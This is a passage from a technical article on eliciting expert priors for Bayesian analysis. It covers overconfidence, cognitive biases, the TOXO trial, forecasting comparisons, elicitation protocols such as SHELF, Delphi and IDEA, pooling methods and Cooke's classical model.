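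In a decisive comparison, experts would state their priors before seeing the data. Researchers would then train several models on the same random samples of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 cases and test them on the same held-out cases. One model would use the elicited priors. The others would include a model with a weakly informative prior, an empirical Bayes model and a pretrained network such as TabPFN, because beating a flat prior with 10 cases proves little. If the model with elicited priors did as well with 20 cases as the best alternative did with 50, the elicited priors would be worth 30 observations on that problem.

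The researchers would have to repeat this on many problems with different experts, since a single panel might be unusually lucky or unlucky. Zou and Liu ran a similar comparison with language models instead of experts. Such comparisons with human experts are very scarce, although Azzolina, Berchialla and colleagues, in *Prior Elicitation for Use in Clinical Trial Design and Analysis* (2021), found about 470 papers on elicitation, 42 of them about clinical trials. Most of the work in a decisive comparison would be recruiting and questioning the experts, because researchers could use existing datasets for the rest.

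## How accurate experts' stated probabilities are

An elicited prior is worth its effective sample size only if the expert's errors are typically about as large as she says they are. Psychologists test this by asking people for intervals and counting how many contain the true value. If people were well calibrated, 90% of their 90% intervals would contain it, but *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, puts the usual figure at about 50%. For experts, Falconer and colleagues cite research in which as few as 65% of 95% intervals contained the true value.

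### What overconfidence does to a prior

Suppose the doctor had kept the best guess of her Beta(6, 14) prior but given intervals half as wide, so that the standard deviation was 0.05 instead of 0.10. With m as the effective sample size, the formula for a Beta prior's variance then becomes

0.21 / (m + 1) = 0.05², which gives m = 83

Her prior would count as much as data from 83 patients instead of 20, although she would know nothing more about the treatment. After 12 of 20 patients responded, her estimate of the response rate would be 0.36 instead of 0.45.

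A prior's weight depends on the square of its width, so we can estimate how much a given degree of overconfidence inflates that weight. In a normal distribution, the central 90% extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean and the central 50% extends 0.67. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, her standard deviation should have been about 2.4 times as large (1.64/0.67), and her prior has about six times the weight it should. The table applies this calculation to a normal prior with a stated weight of 20 observations. The last column uses the crossover rule and assumes that the expert's errors average out to zero over many questions.

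| 90% intervals that contain the truth | Stated width as a share of the right width | Weight the prior should have had | Sample size beyond which it does harm on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 20 | None |
| 80% | 78% | 12 | None |
| 65% | 57% | 6 | 18 |
| 50% | 41% | 3 | 5 |

A mildly overconfident expert, whose 90% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time, still improves the average estimate at every sample size. But if the intervals contain it only 50% of the time, which McKenzie and colleagues describe as typical, the expert's prior makes the average estimate worse after about five observations.

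The simplest remedy is to widen everyone's intervals by a fixed proportion. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, suggests stretching an intuitive range by half, on a logarithmic scale where that suits the quantity. In the post's example, a range of 20,000 to 100,000 for the career passing yards of the American footballer Tom Brady becomes 13,000 to 150,000, though the true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. Stretching the doctor's intervals by half would cut her prior's weight from 20 patients to about 8, which would discard useful information if she was already well calibrated.

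### Anchors, memories and the form of the question

Much of the worry about elicitation goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge probabilities with mental shortcuts that usually work but lead to predictable errors. One of these errors is anchoring, which means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. In their best-known experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

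A facilitator who mentions a response rate from an earlier trial could influence the doctor in the same way. The doctor could also anchor on her own best guess and set the ends of her interval too close to it. To avoid this, the organisers of the bronchiolitis workshops asked for the lowest and highest plausible numbers first.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1973, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged which sex was more common, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Falconer and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has just seen a patient develop a blood clot on a new drug and so overestimates the risk. They also describe a tendency to spread probability too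 evenly across categories, which could affect an expert placing chips in bins.

Calibration also depends on whether people are asked for values or for probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to consider 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and give a value that each had a 10% or a 90% chance of falling below. They gave a second group the medians of these answers and asked for the odds that each was above or below the truth. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's judgments, but the second group's median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events it had defined as 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, since events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time.

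Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's intervals are sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be, and that overconfidence varies greatly with how the researcher asks for them. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they separately gave a number they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high, even though the two questions are logically the same. A likely reason is that the second version makes people search their memory twice, once for reasons the value might be low and once for reasons it might be high.

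A blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern describes an experiment in which 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time with the first method and 57% of the time with the second. If the best guesses were equally good, the second method's intervals must have been about 1.5 times as wide. A statistician who built priors from these intervals would treat the same people as having about 2.4 times as much information under the first method, only because the questions were worded differently.

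Other formats do even better. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study that asked experts for a realistic lower limit, upper limit and best guess, and then how confident they were that the interval contained the truth. When the researchers converted these to 80% intervals, 68% contained the truth. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran had people divide 100% of probability among ranges that covered every possible value. The resulting intervals contained the truth significantly more often than when people gave a 90% interval directly or gave the 5% and 95% points separately. Haran's method is similar to the roulette method with chips, so the roulette method may have an advantage besides being easy to use.

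Soll and Klayman also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were than when they gave intervals. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that interval questions exaggerate how overconfident people are in general. Overconfidence in intervals still matters for priors, because a prior has a scale as well as a centre, and the facilitator usually has to get the scale from an interval or something like one.

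### Five experts and the TOXO trial

Few experiments have compared elicited priors with the results of a real trial. In the TOXO trial, the priors matched the results poorly. Starting in September 1990, US researchers tested whether a low dose of either pyrimethamine or clindamycin would prevent toxoplasmosis, an infection that can inflame the brain in people with AIDS. They stopped giving clindamycin the following March because of its side effects, leaving only the comparison of pyrimethamine with placebo.

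In *Graphical elicitation of a prior distribution for a clinical trial*, Chaloner, Church and colleagues (1992) questioned five experts while the trial was running, before any of them had seen outcomes. Each expert first gave a best guess for the share of placebo patients who would develop the infection within two years. Assuming that guess was correct, the expert then gave quartiles for the same share among patients on pyrimethamine. Software fitted a curve to the quartiles, and the expert adjusted it with sliders and redrew it with a mouse until it looked right. Three experts needed about half an hour, and one needed more than an hour.

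The software converted each expert's curve into a prior for the treatment's effect, using

β = log[−log(1 − p_drug)] − log[−log(1 − p_placebo)]

Here β is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, the rate of infection on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. An expert who expects 20% of patients on placebo and 10% on the drug to become infected is predicting a hazard ratio of 0.47.

| Expert | Background | Best guess for placebo patients within two years |
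|---|---|---|
| A | Physician at a university AIDS clinic | 69% (infection or death) |
| B | Physician specialising in the neurology of AIDS | 20% |
| C | Physician at a community clinic | 75% |
| D | Manager of AIDS trials | 18% |
| E | Infectious disease epidemiologist | 65% |

All five gave a high probability to a large benefit from pyrimethamine. In the trial, 12 of the 264 patients on pyrimethamine developed the infection (4.5%), compared with 4 of 132 on placebo (3.0%). The trial stopped early, after a median of about eight months, so these figures don't cover two years. But even if placebo patients had kept developing infections at the same rate, only about 9% would have had one within two years, half the lowest guess. Deaths were also more common on pyrimethamine, with 46 (17%) compared with 13 (10%) on placebo.

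The experts had some excuse for overestimating the number of infections. Every patient was taking a drug to prevent a type of pneumonia, and during the trial many switched to one that also seems to prevent toxoplasmosis. Only 1 of 218 patients on that drug developed toxoplasmosis, compared with 7 of 117 on an alternative. The experts could not have learned of this apparent protection from past patients, but it doesn't explain why all five were so confident that pyrimethamine would help.

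According to Brownstein and colleagues, the trial's monitors would have been warned later that pyrimethamine might be harmful if they had used these priors. The warning came early with a flat prior, but later with an equal mixture of the five experts' priors, because the data first had to outweigh the experts' optimism. Each expert's prior would also have delayed the warning if used alone, and those of C and E, the most optimistic, would have delayed it longest.

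This effect can be large. Suppose an expert's best guess is that pyrimethamine halves the death rate, and she is 95% sure that the hazard ratio is between 0.25 and 1. In the trial's final report, the relative risk of death on the drug was 2.5 (95% interval 1.3 to 4.8). This result gives a 99.7% chance that the drug increases deaths if we start from a flat prior, but only a 74% chance if we start from hers, which might not be enough to stop a trial.

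The comparison by Brownstein and colleagues is slightly unfair to four of the experts because it counted infections and deaths together, and Chaloner and colleagues report that only expert A had given beliefs about that combined outcome. The trial's designers had planned to treat deaths from other causes as unrelated to the treatment. A rejected this, reasoning that patients whom the drug saved from toxoplasmosis might die of something else, and guessed that 54% of patients on active treatment would die without getting toxoplasmosis, compared with 51% on placebo. The trial showed that A was right to count deaths but wrong to expect the drug to do more good than harm.

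### Experts against the public and simple formulas

In a larger test during the pandemic, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians in April 2020 for four predictions about the end of that year, with a 75% interval for each (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They put the same questions to 2,086 members of the public. The last column of the table shows results for the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test.

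| Quantity | Experts' median guess | Outcome | Experts whose interval contained it | Numerate public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% |

On average, the experts' intervals contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, when they should have contained three. By the normal calculation, their intervals were about half as wide as they should have been, much like those of the second, overconfident version of the doctor. The experts were still more accurate than the public on every question, and far better calibrated. They were closest on the British fatality rate, possibly because they had seen the early estimates.

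The survey probably makes experts look worse than a proper elicitation would. Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media and asked for quick guesses with nothing at stake. They also asked for the best guess before the interval, which encourages anchoring. The four questions were closely related, and the outcomes for all but the number of deaths were estimates.

Specialists' forecasts could be far off even a week ahead. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed infectious disease modellers repeatedly from February to May 2020. In mid-March, 18 modellers gave a combined 80% range of about 7,000 to 24,000 reported US cases by 22 March, but the actual number was 33,404. The group's range for US deaths by the end of the year, 195,000 to 1.2 million, contained the official count of 379,705.

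Mathematical models also predicted the COVID-19 pandemic poorly. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three earlier comparisons of people with models, one for influenza and two for COVID-19. In all three, people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but the combined models predicted COVID-19 deaths better than people did. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a formula can use that pattern to predict them, whereas cases depend on how the public and governments will behave.

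Formulas did better at predicting the cost of energy technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past forecasts for six technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from interviews with experts and others from simple rules. Wright's law, for example, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

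cost = a × (total production)^(−b)

With b = 0.47, each doubling cuts the cost by 28%, the rate that *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports for batteries. Under another rule, Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the rules' 90% ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost. The middle of the rules' range was also closer to that cost for five of the six technologies, though both methods predicted costs that were too high for five of the six. The researchers warn against generalising from a few related technologies over at most ten years. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* gives a later example from a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks.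 In those forecasts, battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024.

A fair way to test experts is to give them the same historical data as a formula and compare their predictions. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) did this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, using 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Teams of social scientists received more than three years of data and predicted the next 12 months. The organisers compared the teams' errors with those of three crude methods, which were the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like past ones) and a straight trend line.

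In the first tournament, with 86 teams, the scientists were significantly better than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, and they beat the average member of the public on only four. Six months later, with newer data and 120 teams, they were better than all three methods on five measures, but they predicted polarisation significantly worse than a trend line did. The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, when past trends were an unusually poor guide, so an understanding of society should have given the scientists an advantage over a trend line.

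Teams of scientists were more accurate if their members had published on the subject, came from several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on earlier data. Winning once was a poor sign of skill, since only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

### How much disagreement matters

Experts B and C in the TOXO trial were both physicians who treated people with AIDS, but one expected 20% of placebo patients to develop the infection and the other expected 75%. At least one of them had to be badly wrong, so an analyst can tell from wide disagreement that some estimates are poor before the trial produces any data. Agreement is less informative, since all five experts expected pyrimethamine to work and the trial did not show that it did.

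In 2022, Angelika Stefan and colleagues elicited priors for typical effect sizes from six psychologists and used them to reanalyse 1,710 published studies. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there isn't. The size of the Bayes factor depended on whose prior they used, but the qualitative conclusion often didn't.

Whether experts' disagreement matters depends largely on how much data there is. Suppose one doctor's prior for a treatment's response rate is Beta(6, 14), with a mean of 0.30, and another's is Beta(14, 6), with a mean of 0.70. After 12 of 20 patients respond, their estimates are 0.45 and 0.65, and they might well recommend different treatments. After 120 of 200 respond, the estimates are 0.57 and 0.61. Disagreement also matters more when people have to make decisions during a study, as the TOXO monitors did.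 Partly for this reason, Chaloner and colleagues collected several priors. They suggested stopping a trial once the results would convince most of the people who need to act on them.

### The defence of experts

In 2008 the statistician Mary Kynn argued that people who write about elicitation had misapplied the research on biases by citing experiments from the 1970s and ignoring later work in psychology. Many of those experiments tested students on subjects they knew little about, and asked for the probability of a single event. People often reason better about frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar patients would recover. On this view, the experiments don't show how accurate experts are when asked about frequencies in their own field.

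Kynn's objection is strong for the wheel of fortune experiment, since few participants can have known much about the membership of the United Nations. It is weaker for overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the technology industry and the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts' best guesses were closer to the truth, but their intervals were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices. Recchia and colleagues also cite Lin and Bier's analysis of about 5,000 90% intervals from 27 studies in Roger Cooke's database of expert performance. Nearly all the intervals came from professionals answering important questions in their own fields. In every study, fewer than 90% of the intervals contained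 the true value, though the percentage varied widely and experts were underconfident on some questions.

The experiment by McKenzie and colleagues suggests that expertise improves the centre of a prior more reliably than its scale. Expertise has value, because a novice who gave intervals as narrow as the expert's would be wrong more often. But the expert narrows her interval by at least as much as her guess improves, which is a mistake because the interval was already too narrow.

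Weather forecasters show that overconfidence is avoidable. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time, and their other probabilities were similarly accurate. Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the result the next, which exposes overconfidence quickly. If a well-calibrated person gave ten 90% intervals, five or more would miss the true value in only about one in 600 such sets. For someone whose intervals contain the true value only half the time, this would happen more often than not. A forecaster could collect ten results in a fortnight, but a specialist in a rare disease might wait a career for ten relevant trials.

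Incentives also affect how well calibrated experts are. Recchia and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, perhaps because their superiors hold them to account for mistakes. Recchia and colleagues also cite research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which political experts who advised governments and gave interviews more often were more overconfident. The best-known specialist may therefore be a poor choice for an elicitation.

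### Choosing variables and weighing them

Psychologists found a different pattern when they compared experts with formulas that used the same information. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to prison. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Robyn Dawes later showed that the weights in such a formula hardly need to be right. An expert chooses the variables and says whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. The analyst puts them on a common scale, reverses those that lower the outcome, and adds them up:

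score = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k

In one dataset Dawes discussed in 1979, graduate students predicted the grades of other graduate students from ten facts about each. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Weighting the ten facts equally gave a correlation of 0.60, and random weights with the correct signs averaged 0.51. These judges were students, but Dawes found similar patterns elsewhere and concluded that people are good at choosing and coding variables but bad at combining them.

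Equal weights do so well because the scores they give can correlate closely with those from the best formula. If the best formula weights three variables 3, 2 and 1, and every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3, an equally weighted score has a correlation of 0.97 with the best one. Getting a sign wrong or leaving out an important variable usually reduces accuracy far more than using equal weights does. People who combine the variables in their heads also change the weights from one case to the next, while a formula keeps them fixed.

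Brownstein and colleagues give an example of how hard it is to combine judgements mentally. Scientists had a model of how much carbon the vegetation of England and Wales absorbs in a year, and supplied distributions for unknown inputs such as how long leaves live. Their instinct was to run the model once with every input at its best guess, which gave 9.06 million tonnes. When statisticians accounted for the uncertainty in all the inputs, the expected total was 7.46 million, with a standard deviation of 0.55 million. The best guesses turned out to be nearly ideal for plant growth, so almost any departure from them reduced the total. This surprised the scientists, although it followed from their own judgements. The example compares two calculations and doesn't show how close either was to the true amount.

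*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, published by Sievert and colleagues in 2024, describes a method for projecting the costs of technologies too new to have a cost history. Experts predict costs poorly, so they instead rate two things within their competence, namely how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs fell for earlier technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Wide ranges overlap more easily, so this is weaker evidence than accurate best guesses would be.

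Dawes's result needs qualifying for Bayesian models, because his judges had seen many students with good and bad marks and so knew whether each variable predicted a better or worse outcome. The TOXO experts had never seen pyrimethamine prevent toxoplasmosis in patients like these, and all five were wrong about the direction of its effect. When experts have seen many similar cases and learned how they turned out, they are best at judging which variables matter, the direction of their effects, and roughly how often something happens. For an untested treatment, even the sign of the effect is a forecast, so the prior should put substantial probability on both sides of zero. An expert's statement of her own uncertainty deserves the least trust unless it can be checked against a record of her similar judgements.

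## Whether protocols and pooling correct expert error

To reduce expert error, people who run elicitations follow a protocol, a fixed procedure for questioning a group, with steps that guard against particular mistakes. They also pool the experts' distributions, combining them into one with a formula, in the hope that individual errors will partly cancel out.

### How three protocols run a group

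The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, ends with a distribution that the group itself has agreed on. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the main steps:

1. The facilitator explains probability and has the experts practise on a toy problem, so that they understand the questions.
2. The experts declare any stake in the result and describe their experience and evidence. This alerts the facilitator to possible bias and reminds the experts of everything they know, including the less memorable cases.
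3. Each expert privately gives a lowest and a highest value, then a median and quartiles. The limits come first to reduce anchoring and overconfidence.
4. Software fits a distribution to each expert's answers. The group looks at all of them and discusses why they differ.
5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. Experts can accept this without giving up their own opinion, so pride and personal interests should matter less.
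6. The facilitator describes some consequences of the agreed distribution, and the group revises it if they look wrong.

A senior or forceful expert may still steer the meeting. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert fills in a questionnaire. The facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and the experts revise theirs over one or more further rounds. Rank has less influence, and people can change their minds without embarrassment, but misunderstandings can easily go uncorrected if the experts don't talk to each other.

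IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts answer alone, discuss the anonymous answers, and then answer alone again. A formula combines the second set of answers, so nobody is under pressure to agree.

### IDEA in rare-disease trials

Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, recommend the IDEA protocol for rare diseases, where specialists are few and live far apart. They list five earlier rare-disease trials with elicited priors, including MYPAN, none of which used a standard protocol.

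The primer advises recruiting 10 to 20 experts, preferably people not involved in the trial, and spreading them over several video calls if necessary. Two independent specialists check the wording of the questions. The experts read a dossier of evidence beforehand and practise by predicting the next day's temperature at noon. They then estimate how many of 20 typical patients would have the outcome, giving lower and upper limits before a best guess, as in the bronchiolitis workshops. They also say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between their limits. An analyst shows the group an anonymous plot of each expert's answers, and the facilitator asks why they differ. About 15 minutes is usually enough for two quantities.

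Jiang and colleagues advise eliciting only the response to standard care if a treatment is new to the experts. Following this advice would have kept the TOXO experts' optimism about pyrimethamine out of the analysis.

More questionably, the primer also tells facilitators to show experts the effective sample size of their answers and have them adjust those answers so that the prior won't dominate the trial data. This helps if an expert is overconfident, but a well-calibrated expert would have to claim more doubt than she has. An analyst who distrusts the experts' intervals could instead widen the prior afterwards, so that readers can see the change.

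Jiang and colleagues say they can't compare the accuracy of the protocols, because rare diseases provide so few outcomes to check. They prefer IDEA because SHELF needs a meeting and the other main alternative, Cooke's classical model, needs test questions with known answers, which are hard to find for a rare disease. The bronchiolitis workshops used IDEA, so that trial's result will test one set of IDEA priors, though it won't show whether another protocol would have done better.

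### Which steps have experimental support

Researchers have tested Delphi more than the other two. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. The studies also mostly scored best guesses, so they support using Delphi to set the centre of a prior more than its spread.

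Some evidence also supports IDEA's four-part question format. In calibration research, the 80% intervals it produced contained the true value 68% of the time, a better result than most formats produce.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with pooling formulas during preparations for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists answered ten questions with known answers, first alone online and later in a SHELF meeting. Lower is better in the first two score columns, and higher is better in the last.

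| | Squared error of the median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Pool with equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Pool with Cooke's weights | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores that take the whole distribution into account. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because the specialists were answering the same questions a second time, now with a facilitator who could explain them. One specialist had given very different answers from the others on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people, possibly because the scale was confusing, and moved closer to them after the discussion. Clearing up misunderstandings is a benefit of discussion. The SHELF distributions were narrower than the pooled ones, and with three specialists and ten questions it is hard to tell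 whether they were too narrow.

The main argument for the remaining steps, such as declaring interests or imagining an impartial observer, is that they seem likely to help. Showing that one of these steps works would require randomly assigning many experts to versions of a protocol with and without it.

### Pooling two doctors who disagree

The linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

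p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + w₂p₂(θ) + … + w_k p_k(θ)

The logarithmic pool multiplies them, and a constant K makes the probabilities add up to one:

p(θ) = K × p₁(θ)^w₁ × p₂(θ)^w₂ × … × p_k(θ)^w_k

The weights usually add up to one. If every weight in the logarithmic pool is one, the pool counts each expert in full.

The two doctors' priors for a response rate are Beta(6, 14) and Beta(14, 6), so one expects 30% of patients to respond and the other expects 70%. Every method in the table gives a mean of 0.50.

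| Method | Result | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance that the rate is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, half weight each | Two peaks | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 16% |
| Logarithmic, half weight each | Beta(10, 10) | 0.11 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 63% |
| Logarithmic, each in full | Beta(19, 19) | 0.08 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 78% |
| Average of the doctors' quantiles | One peak | 0.10 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 67% |

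Each doctor gives only a 16% chance to a rate between 0.4 and 0.6, and the linear pool keeps it at 16%. The logarithmic pool that gives both doctors full weight raises it to 78%, putting most of the probability on a range that both think unlikely. Williams and colleagues chose the linear pool partly for this reason. A logarithmic pool also gives zero probability to any value that even one expert rules out.

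Multiplying the priors counts each doctor's belief in full. That would be right if their beliefs came from separate patients, because it would be like merging two datasets. But two such datasets would rarely disagree this much. The doctors' best guesses are 0.4 apart, nearly three times the expected standard deviation of the difference. At least one doctor is probably overconfident, and the formula doesn't account for this.

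The linear pool also responds better to data. After 12 of 20 patients respond, Bayes' rule puts 84% of the pool's weight on the more optimistic doctor, and the estimate becomes 0.62. The logarithmic pool that counts both doctors in full gives 0.53. But the linear pool never becomes more certain when experts agree. If two doctors had seen different patients and both arrived at Beta(6, 14), the pool would still be Beta(6, 14).

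IDEA recommends averaging quantiles. This is easy, but the result is about as narrow as one doctor's prior, however much the two doctors disagree. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another whose interval is 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, which neither believes. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), averaged quantiles were badly calibrated on a standard test in 18 of 33 expert panels. Jiang and colleagues call the evidence mixed and offer the equally weighted linear pool as an alternative.

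Pooling experts' whole distributions can produce a better best guess than averaging their individual best guesses. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The right answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 46% larger than taking the median of an equally weighted pool. A likely reason, according to *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, is that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution would predict, and a few of them can badly distort an average. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that adding experts makes averaged best guesses worse but improves the calibration of pooled distributions.

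### Why ten experts may count as fewer than two

Errors cancel only if they differ. Doctors who trained together and read the same journals are likely to make the same mistakes, as the five TOXO experts did when they all expected pyrimethamine to work. Suppose each of k experts makes errors with variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

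σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If k experts make errors with variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With independent experts, the variance would be σ²/k. The average is therefore as precise as one from k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent experts, a result Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published in 1985.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
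|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts provides more than two independent ones would. This matters most for the logarithmic pool. If ten doctors all held a Beta(6, 14) prior, giving each a weight of 1 would produce a pooled prior equivalent to data from 182 patients. Giving each a weight of 0.18, for a total of 1.8, would reduce that to about 35 patients.

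Studies give conflicting estimates of the correlation between experts. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis by one of them, Kevin Wilson, which found correlations of at least 0.67 between experts in 93% of elicitation studies. Cooke and colleagues cite the same line of research as evidence that very few experts have strongly correlated errors. Both could be true if most studies include at least one pair of like-minded experts but most pairs are not like-minded. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) reports that the accuracy of experts' medians is modestly dependent across experts, and that whether their 90% intervals contain the true value is much less so. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin 2026) finds that among economists, 5 to 10 forecasters provide most of the benefit of a larger group, as the formula predicts for moderate correlations.

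### Cooke's classical model

Equal weighting gives a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. Better experts are hard to pick in advance, since research cited by Jiang and colleagues found that publications and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed measuring accuracy instead. In his classical model, experts answer the real questions along with seed questions from their field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. Their performance on the seed questions determines their weights in a linear pool.

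For each seed, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% points, which divide the possible values into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. With N seeds, her calibration score is

C = P(χ² > 2N × Σ s_k log(s_k / p_k))

Here s_k is the share of true values that fell into bin k, p_k is the share expected to fall there, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score below 0.05 usually counts as a fail.

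The information score rewards narrow distributions:

I = average over the seeds of Σ p_k log(p_k / r_k)

where r_k is the width of bin k as a share of the whole range of plausible values. Halving an expert's 90% intervals adds about 0.6. Her weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cut-off, and is otherwise zero. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool itself the highest product of the two scores.

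The table applies this to three invented experts with ten seeds each, assuming that their intervals sit in the middle of the range.

| Width of 90% interval, as a share of the range | True values in each bin | Calibration score | Information score | Weight with no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 1/4 | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 48% |
| 1/8 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.01 | 1.56 | 3% |

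The expert with the narrowest intervals captured only half the true values and lost nearly all her weight. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove her completely.

Most real experts fail this test. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts, and about three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports 75.1% for 453 experts in 45 studies, though the two collections may overlap.

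That figure may be too harsh, because the test assumes that the seeds are independent. In one study that Calleo reanalysed, eight seeds concerned the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. An expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge would miss many of them at once, and the test would count one mistake several times. In three studies of this kind, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates vary with how the dependence is modelled. If seeds in all 45 studies carried half their apparent information, the share of experts failing would drop to 52.5%, still a majority.

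### The dispute over performance weights

In the first large comparison, in 2008, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that this comparison tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, and with the same score used to calculate them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Cooke's weights won in 9 of 14 studies, but if both methods were equally likely to win each study, Cooke's would do at least that well about a fifth of the time.

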